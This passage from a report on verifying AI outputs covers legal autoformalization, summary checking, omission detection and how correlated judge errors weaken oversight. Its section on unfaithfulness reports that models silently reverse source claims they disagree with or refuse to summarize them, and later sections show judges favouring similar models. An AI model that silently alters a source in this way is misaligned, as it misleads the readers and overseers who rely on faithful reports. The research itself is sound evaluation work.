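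- b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e), when either condition is enough to require deletion
- b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e), when deletion requires both

The two formulas disagree when b is true and exactly one of p and e is true. In one resulting story, a hospital holds a patient's records on a legal basis, the retention period ended last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. May the hospital keep the records?

For the real provisions, Vernie and Grabmair compared 304 pairs of trees that had enough conditions in common. About half of the pairs gave the same result in every case. The others disagreed on between 1 and 58,283 combinations of facts. Even among the pairs with the most structural overlap, 58% disagreed somewhere, so a reviewer can't assume that two formalizations are equivalent because they look alike.

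The selection produced 148 stories, and Vernie and Grabmair discuss two. One concerns the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's race from biometric data. The ban has an exception for labelling "lawfully acquired" datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the story, a company sells such a system to police forces. Four models' formalizations ban the system and four allow it, depending on whether they also require the police to have acquired the data lawfully. Commentators disagree about this exception too, and Vernie and Grabmair do not take a side.

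The other story, which exposed a plain mistake, involves a gym manager who improvises a contract term limiting the gym's liability and cannot prove that the customer negotiated it. EU law protects consumers against unfair terms that they did not individually negotiate. Kimi K2.5 treated a term as not negotiated only if the business had drafted it in advance and could not prove negotiation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 required only one of these conditions, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

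But Kimi and GLM also shared an error that comparing the two could not reveal. Both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, while the directive gives it only as one case in which a term always counts as non-negotiated. Formulas A and B could also share an error, because both start counting on the following day. If a court counted the starting day as day one, both deadlines would be a day too late, and the solver would not detect the error.

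Vernie and Grabmair judged the two stories themselves rather than asking a panel of lawyers. They did not measure how faithfully Claude's stories represent the solver's cases or whether Claude matched the conditions correctly. Each model saw only one article, without the definitions, guidelines and court decisions that a lawyer would consult, so some of the disagreements might disappear with more context.

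### Acting safely when the readings differ

When formalizations disagree, choosing the most common one is risky. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, instead arrange them by strictness. In the reporting clause, A is stricter than B, because any report that is on time under A is also on time under B. If the correct reading is one of the two, three things follow:

- A report that satisfies A is on time under either reading, so an operator's software can safely enforce A.
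- A report that fails B is late under either reading, so a regulator that wants to fine only clear violations can use B.
- The reports in dispute are those that satisfy B ∧ ¬A. Acar and Goldweber call such a formula the *ambiguity residue*.

This requires agreement in only one direction, like refinement in compilers. The residue identifies exactly which cases are unclear, which a confidence score does not, so a program could use it to generate the right question for a lawyer.

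In Acar and Goldweber's system, a solver determines which formula is stricter. A language model then judges, one step at a time, whether the extra cases that a looser formula allows still comply with the rule. Wrongly refusing a step makes the result stricter than necessary but still safe, while wrongly approving one may lead the system to allow a violation.

Acar and Goldweber tested the step-by-step system on security rules for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Experts found its choice of formula safe for all 20 rules they examined, while the most common formula was unsafe for 25% of them. When the same language model judged each whole formula separately, it also made unsafe choices for 25% of the rules and rejected every formula for another 30%. In another test, on 152 rules, the step-by-step system made at least three unsafe choices. The mathematical proof of safety assumes that the language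 model never wrongly approves a step, but it did in these three cases.

### What reviewers had to correct

Comparing formalizations cannot catch an error that they all share, so people who know the law still need to review them. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), legal experts reviewed rules that a custom version of ChatGPT-5 had extracted from Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data. PROLEG, the target language, can represent exceptions and the burden of proof, so it could capture how that burden differs between the two versions of the reporting clause in the first section.

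| What the GDPR contains | What ChatGPT produced | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Vital interests" as a ground for processing | Only interests essential for life or physical integrity | Excludes other interests, possibly including property |
| Processing before a contract, at the person's request | A rule about when such processing is unlawful, without the request | Misses processing that the company started on its own initiative |
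| Legal obligations under EU or national law | The added words "without an EU legal mandate" | The phrase is not in the source |

A solver would not flag any of these rules, because none of them contradicts itself. The study covered one article and did not count the errors, so it shows what kinds of errors to expect but not how common they are.

In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) had GPT-4o translate section 121 of the US tax code into the programming language Prolog. The section exempts up to $250,000 of profit from a home sale, or $500,000 for a married couple, if the sellers meet certain two-year requirements. People who have to move early, for example for a new job, may get a reduced exemption. The tax scholar Sarah Lawsky had already found that the section does not specify how to reduce the exemption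 when only one spouse meets the requirements.

Suppose the other spouse has completed m of the required 24 months:

- Adding two individual limits gives $250,000 + $250,000 × m/24.
- Reducing the joint limit gives $500,000 × m/24.

After 12 months, the couple can exempt $375,000 under one reading and $250,000 under the other. After m months, the gap is $250,000 × (1 − m/24), which falls to zero at 24 months. A tax regulation has since adopted the reading that adds the individual limits.

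GPT-4o's code had four defects. It contained only one of the two readings, so it would have returned $375,000 without any sign of a dispute. It reduced the exemption according to how long the owners had lived in the home, and ignored two other periods that the law counts. It reduced the exemption even for people who met the two-year requirements. It let one spouse's history count for both.

GPT-5 found these defects by comparing the code with Lawsky's formalization, which is possible only where an expert has already formalized the rules. Elsewhere, test cases are a practical substitute. A tax lawyer who can't read Prolog would still notice that a couple who met every requirement had received a reduced exemption. A solver can choose the cases and calculate what the formalization implies for each, so the lawyer only has to judge the results. But as Vernie and Grabmair point out, a wrong formalization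 can give the right result in a particular case, so one correct result is weak evidence that the formalization is right.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS has offered this kind of checking as a commercial service, Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. A company uploads its rules, a language model translates them into formal logic, and the company can review the translation by reading it in structured English or running test cases. The service then checks a chatbot's answers against the rules.

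An, Bayless and colleagues give the example of a park's admission fees in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a visit in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly answers that it isn't. The obvious calculation gives a price of $35.75, but it leaves out credits, which visitors can buy for 60 cents each and use as a dollar at the gate. Using 15 credits reduces the senior discount but still brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this counterexample, while Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the chatbot's answer.

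To catch translation errors, three language models translate each answer separately, and a solver checks whether the translations have the same meaning. By default, the service confirms an answer only if all three translations agree. An and colleagues tested the service on 1,131 correct and 558 incorrect answers, and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging the answers directly.

| Method | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were correct | "Soundness" |
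| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 400 (35.4%) | 35 (6.3%) | 92.0% | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) | 92.7% | 97.1% |

An and colleagues define soundness, shown in the last column, as one minus the share of all answers that were incorrect but accepted. In the first row, this is 1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%. This is not soundness in the strict sense, and a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. The fourth column matters more to someone who receives an accepted answer, and it shows that about one accepted answer in 18 was wrong.

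By that measure, the service was only slightly more reliable than Claude with extended thinking, which accepted almost four times as many correct answers. But the service let through far fewer incorrect answers overall, and it shows which rules led to a verdict, so a person can check the reasoning.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* repeated the figure in June 2026. AWS may have measured it on different data. In An and colleagues' test, 42.4% of all the service's verdicts were right, which is accuracy in the ordinary sense. The figure was this low because the service failed to confirm most of the correct answers.

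A verdict of "valid" also covers only what the formalization can express. AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may pass. Lean certificates for prose have the same extraction problem. The guide recommends source documents with clear, unambiguous rules, but many statutes don't meet that standard.

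Even a correct translation and a valid proof can leave readers with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people routinely infer more from a sentence than it logically implies. Suppose a chatbot tells an operator, "After an incident with injuries, you must report it to the regulator or inform your customers." In standard logic, this follows from the duty to report, because "P or Q" is true whenever P is true. But most operators would conclude that they could choose between the two. Chan and colleagues suggest having language models check for such misleading conclusions after the solver finishes, since the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

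### Words without fixed limits

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal terms have an *open texture*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to cars, but may or may not apply to bicycles or toy cars, and no drafter can foresee every such case. Terms such as "reasonable", "injury" and "freely given" also have clear cases, but there is no complete list of what they cover. This is a serious objection to formalization, because a solver requires every condition to be either true or false.

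A programmer can make such a term computable by replacing it with a definite test, for example by turning "a reasonable time" into 48 hours, but the legislature did not adopt that limit. ChatGPT did something similar with the GDPR's requirement that people give consent freely. It produced a rule that consent is not free if a company makes a service conditional on it and does not need the data for the contract. The experts in the PROLEG study objected that such pressure is a matter of degree and only one of several factors to weigh.

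The alternative is to leave the term as an input, as formulas A and B do with `injury`. The proof then covers only the reasoning that uses the term. The solver can work out when a report is due if there was an injury, but a person has to decide whether a panic attack after an incident counts as an injury.

Defenders of formalization can reply that it exposes disagreements even when it cannot settle them. For example, the eight models' even split over the AI Act gave lawyers a specific case to argue about instead of a long sentence with an unclear "or". A legislature could use the same method on a draft and correct the wording before voting.

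This reply works better for the structure of a rule than for open-textured words. A and B both use the variable `injury`, so a solver finds no disagreement, even if their programmers had different injuries in mind. Vernie and Grabmair's method has the same limit, because it compares two formalizations only down to the most detailed conditions they share. To expose a disagreement about what counts as an injury, several reviewers would have to judge the same list of borderline incidents separately. Their answers could be added to the formalization, but the next unusual incident might not resemble any on the list.

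## Checking summaries

Unlike a formalization, a summary can keep a vague deadline vague, but it is difficult to check because it has to leave things out. Even a good summary never entails its whole source, so a checker can't require entailment in both directions, as it might for a plain-language rewrite.

The usual specification is that the source must support everything in the summary, and the summary must include all required content. A checker needs only the source and the summary to check support, but to check for omissions it also needs a list of the required content, which someone has to write.

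### Precision and coverage

Each half has its own measure:

- precision = claims in the summary that the source supports / all claims in the summary
- coverage = required facts that appear in the summary / all required facts

Many researchers call coverage *recall*. Suppose an operator needs five facts from the reporting clause: the duty falls on operators, they must report incidents, the report goes to the regulator, the deadline is 30 days, and no report is due if the incident caused no injury.

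| Summary | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Operators must report incidents to the regulator within 30 days." | 4/4 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |
| "Operators must report incidents within 30 days, unless nobody was hurt." | 4/4 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |
| "Operators must report incidents." | 2/2 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| "Operators must report incidents to the regulator within 80 days, unless nobody was hurt." | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |

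The top row is the misleading summary from the first section. It has perfect precision even though it drops the exception. A strict judge could object that "incidents" means "all incidents", which the clause contradicts. But people often use a plural for a rule with exceptions, as in "birds fly", so a judge could also reasonably accept the sentence.

The summary in the second row has the same scores and is nearly harmless, since most operators know who their regulator is. Coverage counts all five facts equally unless someone weights them.

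### Four steps and how they fail

Most systems that check support work in four steps:

1. Split the summary into separate claims.
2. Find the passages of the source that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether those passages support the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score or a decision.

Splitting a summary into claims can separate a condition from the duty it limits. A model might extract "Operators must report incidents within 30 days" from "Operators must report incidents within 30 days if someone was hurt". The judge then assesses a claim that isn't in the summary.

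In the second step, the system may find the duty in section 4 but miss an exception in section 12, so the judge approves a claim that the rest of the act contradicts. The system may also split up passages that support a claim only when read together. Such splits caused most of the false rejections in Koomullil's test when GPT-5 saw one paragraph at a time.

The third step depends on what counts as support. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models from early 2026, on material that included EU legislation in 24 languages. Human raters found the human summaries more informative and more faithful. But on one of the five collections, which explains scientific papers to the public, the human summaries scored below the models' average when a checker accepted only claims found in the source, because their writers had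 added background. Their scores recovered once the checker could consult outside sources. For a summary of a statute, the stricter rule is usually safer, because readers may mistake added background for part of the law. An editor can still put explanations in a separate note.

The fourth step usually produces an average, which has the same weakness as a similarity score. If a summary makes 40 claims and the only error is a reversed duty, its precision is still 97.5%.

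### How well models judge support

Hobbs and Hinson tested their system GauntletScore on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of eleven collections of claims. Each claim has a source document and a human label. The claims come from texts such as news summaries, meeting summaries and long answers to questions. The score is balanced accuracy averaged over the eleven collections.

Two fast models check every claim. A slower, more expensive third model also checks it unless the first two are both confident that the source supports it. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree. Before the test, Hobbs and Hinson froze the system and committed to rules for stopping early. They then ran each of the 29,320 claims through it once.

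GauntletScore scored 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.47% to 80.53%. The best system already on the leaderboard, the single model nimble-v4-max, had 79.45%, so the two are statistically tied. On average, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims, but it also accepted 22.8% of unsupported ones.

The collection most like a summary of a long document pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences. GauntletScore caught 33 of its 57 unsupported claims, while one of the two fast models, judging each summary as a whole, caught only 21. In eight of the 15 cases that GauntletScore got right and this model got wrong, reading the summary one sentence at a time exposed a single wrong detail. Splitting also led GauntletScore to reject more supported claims. It accepted 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88% for the fast model, partly because it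 rejected fair paraphrases.

The fixed rule that compares numbers decided few cases and did badly on them. It rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. It may have rejected supported claims because a correct summary can round a figure or add two together, so exact comparison suits copied numbers better than summarized ones.

Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore and keep its code and prompts secret, but they released its verdicts so others can recompute the score. None of the eleven collections is about statutes.

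### Current hallucination rates

Vectara, a company that sells tools for AI search, publishes the best-known ranking of models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles from fields including law, medicine and technology, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The model must use only the article and keep its summary to at most a fifth of the article's length. A detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

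When Vectara introduced this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long and complex articles, such as a page from a processor manual. In the table of 22 October 2026, which Hobbs and Hinson quote, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Some older models had lower rates than newer ones. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

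The length of the summaries may explain part of this. Each claim in a summary can be wrong, so a model that writes less can have a lower error rate without being more accurate on each claim. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries and how often the model refuses to write one, but does not measure what the summaries leave out.

HHEM also makes mistakes, so a difference of a few points between two models could partly reflect how their writing styles affect its scores. Because such detectors have limits, Vectara's researchers developed a second method, FaithJudge, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). It gives a language-model judge examples of hallucinations that people have labelled.

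### When a model disagrees with its source

Some errors in summaries occur because the source contradicts the model's knowledge or beliefs. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 940 pairs of short documents on subjects such as health, social groups and mathematics. The documents in each pair follow the same template and present their main claim as the result of a large study, but one claim agrees with what models generally believe and the other contradicts it. The models only had to summarize each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer.

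All 22 model versions were less faithful when they disagreed with the source, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported only 66.7% of the conflicting claims faithfully. The gap also grew with model size, from 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 points for the version with 70 billion. Asking the larger version to reason first widened its gap to 40.7 points.

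Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to summarize health misinformation and other safety-related claims, which a user would notice. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without warning in 46.9% of these cases, compared with 6.2% for an earlier version. Between the two versions, its developers had trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers included faithful summaries of harmful claims.

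Silent corrections are a particular danger with authoritative texts, because a rule can be binding even if it contradicts science or ordinary usage. EU law on jam, for example, counts carrots as fruit. Old statutes define groups of people in terms that are now offensive, and a model that substitutes a modern term may change who the rule covers. If an old manual contains a limit that engineers now consider unsafe, the summary should report that limit and add a visible warning, because a silently corrected figure would hide the problem from the people responsible for the manual.

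A support check should catch a reversed claim, but a judge that shares the producer's belief might approve it. Exact checks don't have this weakness. If the summary has to quote the operative words next to each important claim, a program can confirm the quotation and a reader can see that the claim contradicts it. The study used artificial documents, so it doesn't show how often models change real statutes. But in *BLT*, Claude 2.1 sometimes returned the familiar wording of a US statute instead of the altered wording it had been given.

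### Precision rewards saying less

A model can raise its precision by leaving out whatever it is unsure of. Measuring the effect of these omissions requires a complete list of the relevant facts, which rarely exists for ordinary documents. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 timing data as such a list. The data show exactly when each driver stopped, which tyres the team fitted, and how much time a move gained. Models were given the data and asked to explain a team's decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese. The table shows the results in Portuguese.

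| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.3 | 88.7% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.4 | 88.6% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.4 | 85.5% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 85.5% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.3 | 85.0% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.7 | 81.5% | 84.4% |

Grok ranks first on precision and Claude last, but they swap places on F1, which combines precision and coverage. Grok covered 83.8% of the facts in English at almost the same precision as in Portuguese, so precision alone would not have revealed how much its Portuguese answers left out. Santillana found a similar effect with weather forecasts.

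The models' instructions had not asked for completeness. When Santillana told five of them to state every fact that the data supported, average coverage fell from 60% to 47%, and only two of the five improved. Running a checker on each answer and sending the model a list of its errors and the specific facts it had missed worked better. A checker can produce that list only if someone has already determined what the answer should contain.

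### Finding what is missing

Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts a medical note summarizing it. A missing allergy can be as dangerous as a wrong one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took complete notes and removed, added or altered one fact. They then gave an LLM judge the transcript with each version of the note.

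Across eight simple designs, the judge scored notes with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. For notes with a missing fact, the rate fell to between 50% and 63%, where 50% is chance. Chen and colleagues had found a similar gap with lists of acceptable answers. Fox and colleagues say the gap arises because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine.

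They also tested a judge from their own production system, whose prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". The first three rows of the table show the results of changing that line.

| Method | Incomplete notes flagged (of 293) | Complete notes flagged (of 112) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with the original line | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Same judge, line deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Same judge, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
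| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts and then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Deleting the line didn't help. Explicitly telling the judge to report omissions helped, but the judge still missed three quarters of the omissions and wrongly flagged one in eight of the complete notes.

The methods in the last two rows replace "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts. The separate check works as follows:

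1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. In a smaller test, the plain judge scored the incomplete note below the complete one 57% of the time. This rose to 63% when the judge had a list of facts but gave one overall score, and to 79% when it gave a separate verdict on each fact. Without a list, the plain judge reached 67% when allowed to reason at length.

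The way the system combines the verdicts also affects how many incomplete notes it catches. Complete notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and incomplete ones 92.9%. The difference is small because a note has about 38 such facts and only one was missing. A threshold on that average caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts and with the same false alarm rate.

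The single prompt in the last row came from an automatic prompt optimizer, which independently found the same approach of listing facts first. The prompt worked well only when the model had room to reason. It costs about 5 cents per note, roughly a tenth as much as the separate checks, but it returns only a score, while the separate checks name the missing fact. Neither method is close to sound. Even when the missing fact was critical, the separate checks caught 39.7% of the notes and the single prompt caught 58.9%. Both nearly always failed when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere.

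Another approach is to change the source instead of reading the summary more closely. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, measure how probable a language model finds a given summary T after reading the source S. They then replace one fact in the source to get S′, and calculate

Δ = ℓ(T | S) − ℓ(T | S′)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. Suppose the source is the reporting clause and someone changes "no injury" to "no pollution". A summary with the exception "unless nobody was hurt" should become much less probable, so Δ is large. A summary without the exception should be about as probable as before, so a small Δ suggests an omission.

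The team tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a particular fact and one without it. The result is the probability that the method rates an incomplete summary as more incomplete than a complete one, where 50% is again chance. It was between 76.4% and 82.5% for four small open models, compared with 64.0% for the best method that uses only the texts. However, rewording the fact in the source without changing its meaning also shifted the summary's probability. After the team subtracted that effect, the result fell to between 59.1% and 62.4%. Much of the signal therefore comes from shared wording, which plain-language summaries of statutes deliberately avoid. The method also provides no way to choose which facts to test.

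### A checklist for court cases

Legal experts have listed 26 items that a summary of a US civil rights lawsuit should contain where they apply, such as the filing date, the parties, the remedies sought and any settlement. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used this checklist to test 12 models on 100 cases, each with about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens of documents. A language model extracted the checklist items from each summary and compared them with those in a summary written by a legal expert.

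The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a coverage of 55.3%, even though its prompt defined all 26 items. For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than coverage. The models did well on simple items such as filing dates and badly on rare or complex ones such as settlements and related cases. All 12 date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher.

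The precision figure comes from comparing Gemini's statements with the expert's summary instead of the court documents, so a true detail that the expert left out also lowered the score. It therefore doesn't mean that a third of the statements were false. Expert summaries can be poor references in other ways. When Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 notes written by clinicians with their transcripts, the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and an average of between 7 and 11 per note.

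Extracting the items first worked better than asking for a summary straight away. When a model read the case documents in sections and filled in the checklist as it went, coverage was on average 28 points higher than in the best models' summaries. A second program could then write the summary from the completed checklist. Dou and colleagues also built an agent that searches the documents for the items. This would let a checker measure coverage without an expert's summary. The agent uses at least 36% fewer tokens than reading everything, but it is less accurate than extracting the items from an expert's summary.

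The checklist was incomplete. In 78% of the cases, the expert's summary contained facts that fit none of the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts. A summary could satisfy the whole checklist and still lack something an expert thought worth including.

### Who decides what is required

When Fox and colleagues asked two advanced models to grade the importance of the same medical details, agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With written grading rules, two models reached 0.66. A physician on the team later reviewed ten facts that the system had graded critical. Without seeing the grades, the physician called only one critical, and after a second look with more context, six. The threshold for an alarm is therefore partly a choice about how cautious to be.

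For a statute, the publisher can make this choice in advance by writing a list of facts for each provision. The list for the reporting clause could be the five facts at the start of this section. A lawyer can approve the list once, and a checker can apply it to every summary of that clause, whether a person or a model wrote it. Each item becomes a question with a definite answer, such as whether the summary mentions the exception for incidents without injury. Models answer such questions more reliably than they detect omissions without a list.

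A checklist written for one provision is safer than a general one like Gavel's. A general checklist might have the single item "exceptions", which a summary could pass by mentioning one exception out of three, while a specific checklist would name all three. A program can help write the specific checklist by finding every "unless", "except" and "subject to" in the act, along with every deadline and amount. The program would miss exceptions that are in another act or follow from a definition, so a person still has to look for those.

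Such a list makes it possible to check a summary's coverage, but the list itself must then be trusted. If the lawyer forgets an exception, any summary can leave it out and still pass. Someone also has to update the list whenever the act changes.

One list also doesn't suit every reader. An operator needs to know about the exception and the deadline, while an injured worker may mainly want to know that the employer has to report the accident. The publisher could write a list for each group of readers, but would have to decide which groups to serve.

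Vectara's limit of a fifth of the source's length would leave three words to summarize the 18-word reporting clause. If the required facts don't fit, the publisher can allow a longer summary or accept a pointer in place of some of them, such as "Exceptions apply: see section 4." An operator who reads that sentence won't know what the exception is, but will know before filing a report that there is one. A program can check that the pointer is there and leads to the right section.

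Lawyers could still argue that a list is too short or emphasizes the wrong things, and comparing the summary with the act wouldn't settle the disagreement. The publisher can at least put the list next to the summary so readers can see what the checker looked for.

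## How errors in the checker limit what acceptance shows

A checklist helps a judge find omissions, but the judge still passes some wrong summaries and rejects some right ones. How often an accepted text is wrong depends on three rates:

- e, the share of the producer's outputs that are wrong;
- m, the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts;
- f, the share of right outputs that the checker rejects.

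Of all outputs, a share em is wrong and accepted, and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) is right and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

r = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong outputs (m = 0.1) and rejects 5% of right ones. If half of the producer's outputs are wrong, then r, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, is 0.05 / 0.525, or 9.5%. If only 5% are wrong, r is 0.005 / 0.9075, or about 0.6%. So r depends on the producer's quality when the checker accepts some wrong outputs. A sound checker accepts none, so m and r are both zero however bad the producer is.

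The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

r / (1 − r) = e / (1 − e) × m / (1 − f)

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by m / (1 − f), where m is the share of incorrect answers the checker accepts and f is the share of correct answers it rejects. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks accepted only 1.8% of incorrect answers, but they also rejected 85% of correct ones, so about one in 18 accepted answers was wrong. If they had rejected only 5% of correct answers, about 0.9% of accepted answers would have been wrong.

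Replacing the model can change a fallible checker's error rates, so they need to be measured again for each new model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on short programming tasks, with a fixed set of tests as the checker. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A better model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones tend to be harder to detect. With m at 31% and e at 5%, r is 1.7% instead of 0.6%.

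That measurement should use the producer's own errors, because planted ones may be easier to catch. It also takes many examples, since even if a checker catches all of 300 wrong outputs, m could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). And m is an average over different kinds of error. The judge that gave legally reversed clauses 6.69 out of 10 might catch nearly every wrong number and still pass many reversed duties.

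### Retrying until something passes

When a checker rejects an output, the system can run the model again to produce another. Suppose half of 1,000 documents are easy, with e = 0.1, and half are hard, with e = 0.9. The checker still has m = 0.10 and f = 0.05.

| Attempts allowed per document | Documents accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Documents left for a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
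| 1 | 525 | 50 (9.5%) | 475 |
| 2 | 659 | 87 (13.3%) | 341 |
| 3 | 728 | 117 (16.1%) | 272 |
| 10 | 935 | 218 (23.3%) | 65 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 249 (24.9%) | 0 |

For any single document, an output accepted on the tenth attempt is no more likely to be wrong than one accepted on the first. Accepted outputs are wrong 49% of the time for hard documents and 1.2% of the time for easy ones, regardless of the attempt. However, allowing more attempts increases the share of hard documents among those accepted. On the first attempt, the checker accepts outputs for 86.5% of easy documents and only 18.5% of hard ones. With unlimited attempts, it eventually accepts an output for every document.

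A rejection is therefore evidence that a document is hard, and retrying until something passes ignores this. Of the 475 documents rejected on the first attempt, about 86% are hard. If the system stops there, a person reviews all 475. A second attempt sends 134 fewer documents to that person but lets through 37 more errors. The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be wrong. Telling the model why the checker rejected its output can improve the next attempt, but the model may fix only what the checker flagged.

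Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the same effect on real programming tasks, most of which were either easy or hard for a given model. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks, where wrong programs were more likely to pass. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all.

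### When two checkers miss the same errors

Another common remedy is to add a second checker and accept only what both accept. Suppose each accepts 10% of wrong outputs. If they err independently, only 1% of wrong outputs get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, 10% still do.

Most real pairs are somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for checkers that accept shares m₁ and m₂ of the wrong outputs:

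share that both accept = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' errors, which is 0 if they err independently. The table uses m₁ = m₂ = 0.10 and e = 0.5. For simplicity, it keeps f at 5%, although two checkers together usually reject more correct outputs than one.

| Correlation ρ | Wrong outputs that both accept | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
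| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade the others. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

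Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so a fair comparison has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that does this and also accounts for the models' confidence. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

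The trend has continued with newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. These three therefore provide as much as 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges.

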